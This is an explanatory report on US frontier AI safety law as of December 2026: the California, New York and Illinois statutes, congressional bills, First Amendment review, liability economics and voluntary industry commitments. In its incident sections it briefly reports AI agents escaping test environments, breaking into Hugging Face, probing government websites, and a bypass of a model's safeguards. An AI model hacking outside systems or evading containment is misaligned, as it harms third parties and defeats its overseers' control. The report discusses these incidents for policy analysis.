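# US federal and state laws to reduce catastrophic AI risk: how they are designed and what the Constitution allows

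## What these laws are and how they came about

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI models, with the aim of preventing disasters those models could cause or help people to cause. The statutes usually define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only a handful of companies train such models. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted such laws since September 2025, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Congress has enacted none, though its members introduced or circulated several bills during 2026.

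These laws address harms that are rare and very large. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, has a typical definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction (a biological weapon is the usual worry), carrying out a cyberattack, or taking harmful action on its own without meaningful human oversight, which people in the field call loss of control.

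Most American AI law does not address catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Only a tiny share of those bills do. The usual contrast is with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which put duties on anyone who developed or used "high-risk" systems for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance or schooling, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. (Colorado replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026.) A bank that buys a model to score loan applications would be covered by a law like Colorado's original act but not by the Illinois law, which applies only to the company that trained the model. The Illinois law may still affect the bank, because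 new disclosures and audits will appear in its contracts with suppliers.

AI catastrophes are rare, which makes laws to reduce their risk awkward to justify. Legislatures can study thousands of files on lending discrimination, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts observes that the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Legislators are therefore relying on tests, near misses and forecasts. How much that matters in court depends on which legal standard a judge applies.

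### State law, federal law and the courts

A developer in San Francisco must comply with federal law and with every state law that applies to it. Each state may legislate for the safety of its residents without asking Congress. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, or where Congress has declared that its own rule shall be the only one, which lawyers call preemption. No federal statute on frontier models exists, so none preempts the three state laws today. The state laws also have influence outside those states, because a developer has little reason to run one safety program for Illinois and another for Ohio. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have roughly 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

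The Constitution limits both the federal government and the states. A company that objects to a safety law can sue the official who enforces it, usually the state attorney general, and argue that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. These laws raise free speech questions because they make developers write and publish documents, and because some bills would let the government stop the release of a model.

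Such a suit can take years, so the company will normally begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement until the judge decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. In speech cases the likelihood of winning matters most, because the Supreme Court has held since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. A judge who predicts that the challenger will win can therefore block enforcement of a safety law for a long time before any trial.

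A challenger can bring a facial challenge, which asks the court to void a law or a whole provision for everybody, or an as-applied challenge, which asks only that the state not enforce it against this company in these circumstances. Facial challenges are harder to win because the challenger must ordinarily show that no application of the law would be valid (*United States v. Salerno*, 1987). In speech cases, the challenger need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. Even so, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back challenges to Florida and Texas social media laws because the lower courts had looked at the most prominent applications and neglected the rest. That decision helps a state defend a frontier AI law against an early facial challenge, because the company would have to show how a duty works across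 all the models and risks it covers when developers have filed few of the documents the law requires.

How hard the judge looks at the law depends on the level of scrutiny, and there are three.

- **Rational-basis review** is the lenient one, and it applies to ordinary economic regulation. The law stands if it has a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The challenger carries the burden, and the legislature needs no data; in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) the Court said that rational speculation was enough. Almost every law survives.
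- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content and, in a closely related form, to many restrictions on advertising. The government must show that the law advances an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Outcomes vary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Court assumed that the law forcing the sale of TikTok burdened speech, applied this test and upheld it.
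- **Strict scrutiny** generally applies to laws that single out speech because of what it says. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses.

If strict scrutiny applies, the case for drafters to consider is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, citing studies that showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression. The Court struck down the ban, holding that the state bore the risk of uncertainty because it had the burden of proof. Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, but a government defending a frontier AI law would have trouble proving that the particular duty it imposed reduced the danger and that no milder one would do, since there has been no catastrophe to cite as evidence. Under rational-basis review,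 this lack of evidence would hardly matter.

### From a veto to three state laws

The first serious attempt at a frontier law, California's SB 1047, failed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

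Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored context by applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He did not reject the bill's aim, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

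Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along similar lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 still selects developers by computing power and company size, which Newsom had criticized. But it drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the shutdown duty, and mostly requires developers to publish and report information. This suggests that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more because of what it required than because of whom it covered, though the models had also changed a good deal in the intervening year.

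New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it to do so in early 2026.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The bill passed with bipartisan votes, and representatives of the AI company Anthropic attended the signing. The law's main addition is a yearly outside audit. Pritzker complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, WTOP News reported. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, a notice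 on EIN Presswire. But National Law Review lists only the annual disclosure statements and the ban on false statements under that date, and lists the safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower channels under 1 January 2028.

More states may pass similar laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a frontier AI bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back next session. California may also add to its existing laws. In October, State Senator Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require large developers to devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). He cannot formally introduce it before the new legislature convenes on 7 December.

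### The incidents of 2026 and the bills in Congress

In July 2026 OpenAI gave legislators an example to cite when it disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models have raised concern that AI could one day evade human control altogether. Representative Sara Jacobs complains, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies write the rules while "their own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Senator Adam Schiff wrote of developers losing control of "rogue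 collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of agents they are testing, but they do not show harm on the scale the statutes define. The bills also do not always cover such incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

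Congress had started work before the breach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The full bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A Los Angeles Times columnist called it the strongest federal proposal so far (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026), a judgment that held for about four months.

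In September, members of Congress announced more proposals, including a permanent ban on "superintelligence" from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and a Stop Rogue AI Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month, he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which nobody has introduced.

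The midterm elections of 3 November then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Stronger proposals came within weeks. Trahan outlined a tougher FRONTIER Act on 19 November, so far without Obernolte's name on it. Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the federal government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

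None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft only to collect comments, and it has no legal standing. An introduced bill must get through committee and pass both chambers with identical text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The president can then veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lieu wants his bill passed before then.

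| Law or bill | Date | Status on 4 December 2026 | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Law | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Law, as amended in early 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Law | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 January 2028 |
| California Frontier AI Safety Act | Announced October 2026 | Not yet introduced | None |
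| Great American AI Act (federal) | Draft released 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | None |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In House committee; revision outlined 19 November | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (federal) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In House committee | None; rules due 90 days after enactment |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban (federal) | Announced 3 September 2026 | Announced; no introduction reported | None |
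| Stop Rogue AI Act (federal) | Announced 9 September 2026 | Announced; no introduction reported | None |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Draft released 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft | None; most provisions 18 months after enactment |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | None |

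## Choosing between voluntary commitments, liability and government rules

A legislature that wants to prevent AI disasters has to decide how much to rely on developers' voluntary commitments, lawsuits after harm occurs (liability), and rules set in advance (regulation). The three state laws are light regulation, since developers still decide how much to spend on safety.

### Shavell's four tests

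Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard comparison of liability and regulation, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argued that the choice between them should depend on four things: whether the government or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when the firm knows more, and the case for regulation is stronger when the firm could not pay or would not be sued.

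A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument in mathematical form. A firm spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. A firm that faces only liability minimizes *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of everything the firm owns. If victims always sue and the firm can pay in full, the two formulas match, and the firm takes the right amount of care without any official having to understand its technology. If some victims don't sue or the firm can't pay in full, it spends too little on care.

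A regulator can order spending on safety directly, so the firm's wealth no longer matters. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows only how dangerous firms are on average, so it sets one standard for all of them. As a result, safer firms spend too much and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000. When each party can pay up to $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than a uniform standard alone. When each party can pay only up to $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard works better, even though $60,000 would cover the average accident.

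### An invented example: the $1 trillion accident

The sums are much larger for frontier AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can pay at most $100 billion and that its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million. Suppose also that the developer could halve the risk by spending $300 million a year on better containment for its AI agents.

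| Per year | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result | Gain of $200 million | Loss of $250 million |

The precaution's benefit to society exceeds its cost, but liability alone gives the developer no reason to take it. The developer's saving from lower liability would match the cost only if it could pay $600 billion in damages. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, the saving would fall from $50 million to $25 million.

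Changing the liability rule does not solve this. Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence gives better incentives when a firm faces insolvency, because the firm can avoid all liability by taking extra care. That is right, but in this example avoiding all liability is worth only $100 million a year to the developer, and the precaution costs three times as much.

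The $100 billion figure is the weakest number in the example. Investors value the largest AI companies far above that, and the owners of a company worth $1 trillion could lose all of it in a bankruptcy. Halving that risk would be worth $500 million a year to them, so they would buy the precaution. They would still spend too little on preventing harms larger than the company's value. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. He also argues that the largest harms greatly exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, and that any part of a court judgment above that value adds no deterrence.

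If a regulator ordered the containment work, society would be $200 million a year better off. But a regulator that knows less than the developer might order the wrong precaution, such as $300 million of extra tests for knowledge of biological weapons when most of the danger comes from agents escaping. If the tests cut the total risk by a tenth, they would prevent $100 million of expected harm, leaving society $200 million a year worse off than with no rule. The developer may also move staff from containment to testing to comply.

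### How frontier AI fares on each test

Developers know more about their models than the government does. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) makes this a main argument against detailed rules, saying that even capable regulators will make some too strict and others too lax. But Shavell's case for liability assumes that a firm knows how dangerous its own activity is, and AI developers often do not. Ramakrishnan points out that nobody yet has a good understanding of some of the worst risks, including the risk that AI systems evade human control. The government may also know things that developers do not, such as classified details of weapons design. In an extension of his model, Shavell shows that regulation does better than liability when firms underestimate a danger the regulator can see.

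The evidence is mixed on whether developers could escape suit. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the harms of climate change, where no one can link a particular flood to a particular power plant. Investigators could probably trace a cyberattack by a developer's own agents, as in the Hugging Face breach. A biological attack would be harder to trace, because the victims would have to show that a model gave the attacker significant help. Weil concedes that lawsuits cannot address some harms. For example, if Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out an unsafe system in response, no court would hold Meta responsible.

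Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to check compliance every year. Shavell (2012) argued that this gives negligence a built-in cost advantage. That advantage matters little for catastrophic AI risk, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to supervise, and liability saves money by waiting for the kind of accident the law is meant to prevent.

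Voluntary commitments draw on developers' own knowledge, can be revised within weeks, and cost the government nothing. But the developer in the example loses $250 million a year by taking the precaution, and a promise changes that only if breaking it would cost the company even more through lost customers, staff or investors. Customers are a weak check because, as Weil argues, much of the risk falls on people who never bought the product. Companies do sometimes accept such costs, though nothing obliges their competitors to do the same. Common Dreams reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

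On these tests, the case for government rules is strongest when the harm would be far larger than a developer could pay for, and weaker when regulators do not know which precautions work. Both conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk, which is why people who agree that the danger is serious can still want different laws.

### The main positions

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would put liability first. He argues that it "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI", which is that developers create risks other people bear. He prefers strict liability because negligence law gives companies a reason only to follow established safety practices, and no established practices are good enough for the most capable systems. He would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, and would have courts add punitive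 damages after near misses. He admits that his approach works badly if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarizes a model bill, also calls for strict liability, on the ground that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gave liability a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on liability. By 2026, he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent parties needed legal power to check developers before harm occurred.

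John Bailey, who wrote the AEI comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. This is a sensible response to the knowledge problem, since regulators can learn enough from disclosures to write better rules later. Transparency does less to change incentives, because the developer in the example could publish an accurate account of its safety work and still not buy the $300 million precaution. It also raises a constitutional concern because it compels companies to speak.

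Other writers want private bodies to do most of the regulating. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and developers must buy oversight from one of them. It also proposes registering frontier models with the government. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposes a voluntary version, which he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. Supporters hope that competing private bodies will keep up with the technology better than an agency can. Ball is open to some mandates, and in a 2025 essay with Ramakrishnan he described transparency duties as the least that frontier regulation might involve.

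In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. For frontier AI, the dispute is therefore about whether forecasts and near misses make that case. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued for a federal moratorium on state AI rules. According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers, and he thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming.

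Supporters of prior approval want the government to be able to block a model before it does any damage. Amodei's November proposal comes close to this. According to Common Dreams, he would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent tests that could lead the government to block it. He also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This knowledge problem is more serious for approval than for disclosure, because when the government approves a dangerous model by mistake, it tells the public that the model is safe.

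Sanders and Casar conclude that prohibition is the only safe course. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Casar wrote after Amodei published his plan, and Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the gas on the way to a cliff. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

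Weil agrees with prohibitionists about much of the problem. He wrote in 2024 that no rules a regulator could write would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. But he concludes that developers should bear the risk themselves, rather than agreeing with Sanders and Casar that nobody should take it. His conclusion depends on a developer or its insurer being able to pay for a large part of the harm.

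### Combining the instruments

Few of these writers want one instrument alone, and Shavell found that liability and regulation usually work best together. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because firms that could do a lot of damage will exceed it to avoid paying for the harm. In his numerical example, where parties can pay $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, adding liability lowers the best standard from about $86 of care to $70. But when firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing. A drafter could therefore rely on liability and modest standards for accidents that a developer can pay for, and on stricter rules for larger ones.

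Compulsory insurance would raise the amount a developer can pay, though perhaps not by enough. If the developer in the example had to carry $100 billion of coverage, priced accurately for the risk, the precaution would save it $100 million a year instead of $50 million, still well short of $300 million. For larger catastrophes, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage that any one of them causes. He also suggests a public backstop like the federal terrorism insurance program, in which the government shares the cost of extreme losses. A company that owes victims nothing has little reason to insure against their claims, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability.

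Insurers may not want to cover AI either. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.

Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because their findings may help a plaintiff. A legal duty to test and report counteracts this. He also suggests extra damages for developers that cause harm after failing to hire independent investigators, though he doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough.

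Regulation weakens liability when the law treats compliance as a defense. Schwartzstein and Shleifer, two economists, argue that a legislature might still want this defense because fear of lawsuits can stop useful work when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator. They conclude that compliance with safety standards should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Weil objects that such a defense replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever qualifies for it. If the developer in the example could gain full immunity by running the regulator's biological tests, it would lose even its $50 million incentive to improve containment.

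*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common in the industry. A plaintiff could argue that a developer fell short of a published standard. This gives existing promises more weight, but may lead company lawyers to advise against new ones. A law that requires every large developer to publish a safety framework removes the option of saying nothing, though a developer can still promise very little.

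## What voluntary commitments have achieved

AI developers began making public safety promises to governments in 2023, two years before any American law required them to publish a safety framework. The promises carry no penalties of their own, but they have become more specific, and the latest sets a date for hiring auditors.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
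|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight practices, including outside testing and better security | Nobody | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if a model's risks are too high | Mostly the company itself | No penalty |
| Companies' own frameworks, from 2023 | Stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous | The company's staff and board | No penalty in the framework; state laws now add some |
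| Federal model reviews, June 2026 | Early government access to the most capable models | Federal officials, under unpublished rules | No penalty in the order |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its board | No penalty |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behavior by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly,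 research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

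Companies did best on commitments that also helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Only those two red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks.) Content labels had the highest average, 92%, but this overstates compliance because half the companies made no audio or visual models and mostly passed by default.

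These scores depend on what companies published, so they do not measure how many promises the companies kept. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required publication. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies publish that evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing.

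### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organization that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least four of the original signatories had not published one.

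Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before continuing to train it. The company interprets the tests and can rewrite the framework at any time. State laws now penalize large developers that depart from their published frameworks, but the laws let developers decide most of what the frameworks contain.

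Anthropic originally pledged to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge in a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When developers make their caution depend on what their rivals do, the least cautious company can set the standard for all of them.

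Developers did pause some work later in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). AP reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that the later six-week delay affected pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

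These pauses show that companies sometimes delay unilaterally despite competition. But they came after models had broken into or probed other organizations' systems, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Nothing in 2026 shows that a company would pause in the harder case covered by Anthropic's original pledge, where it would have to stop before anything went wrong, perhaps for many months, while its rivals continued.

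### Federal review before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had agreements with several developers to test models before release, and the White House planned to build on them. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in May 2026, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe how David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning with worries that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The two law professors thought the draft was about as mild as a federal response could be. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to his Lawfare biography.)

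On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order with a review period of 30 days instead of 90. A developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. The process does not test for biological weapons risks or loss of control. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of AI models.

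Officials agreed on the framework's details with leading developers on 4 August but decided not to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" products, and some don't know whether they could submit their models.

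In June, the government also showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after government testers had helped examine its safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specific reason, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the department's export-control bureau uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license.

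The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

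Federal review is therefore legally voluntary, but less so in practice. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. A developer that declines a review breaks no rule, but it knows that the Commerce Department can restrict its model within days. Cooperating may not protect it either, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer, who argues for permissionless innovation, called the August arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The text of the order does not go that far, but the phrase fairly describes what happened to Fable 5.

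### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). First, each company must monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking systems "in unintended ways". Second, an internal team must check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator must check them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

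Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the Accord does not set a common testing method. Under its four clauses, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the company does not have to publish them. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duties. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord.

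The Accord had no timetable until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, which is more than they could do with most of the 2023 commitments. They will find it harder to judge the audit unless the company publishes the auditor's instructions and findings.

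### The case for promises, and the problem of competition

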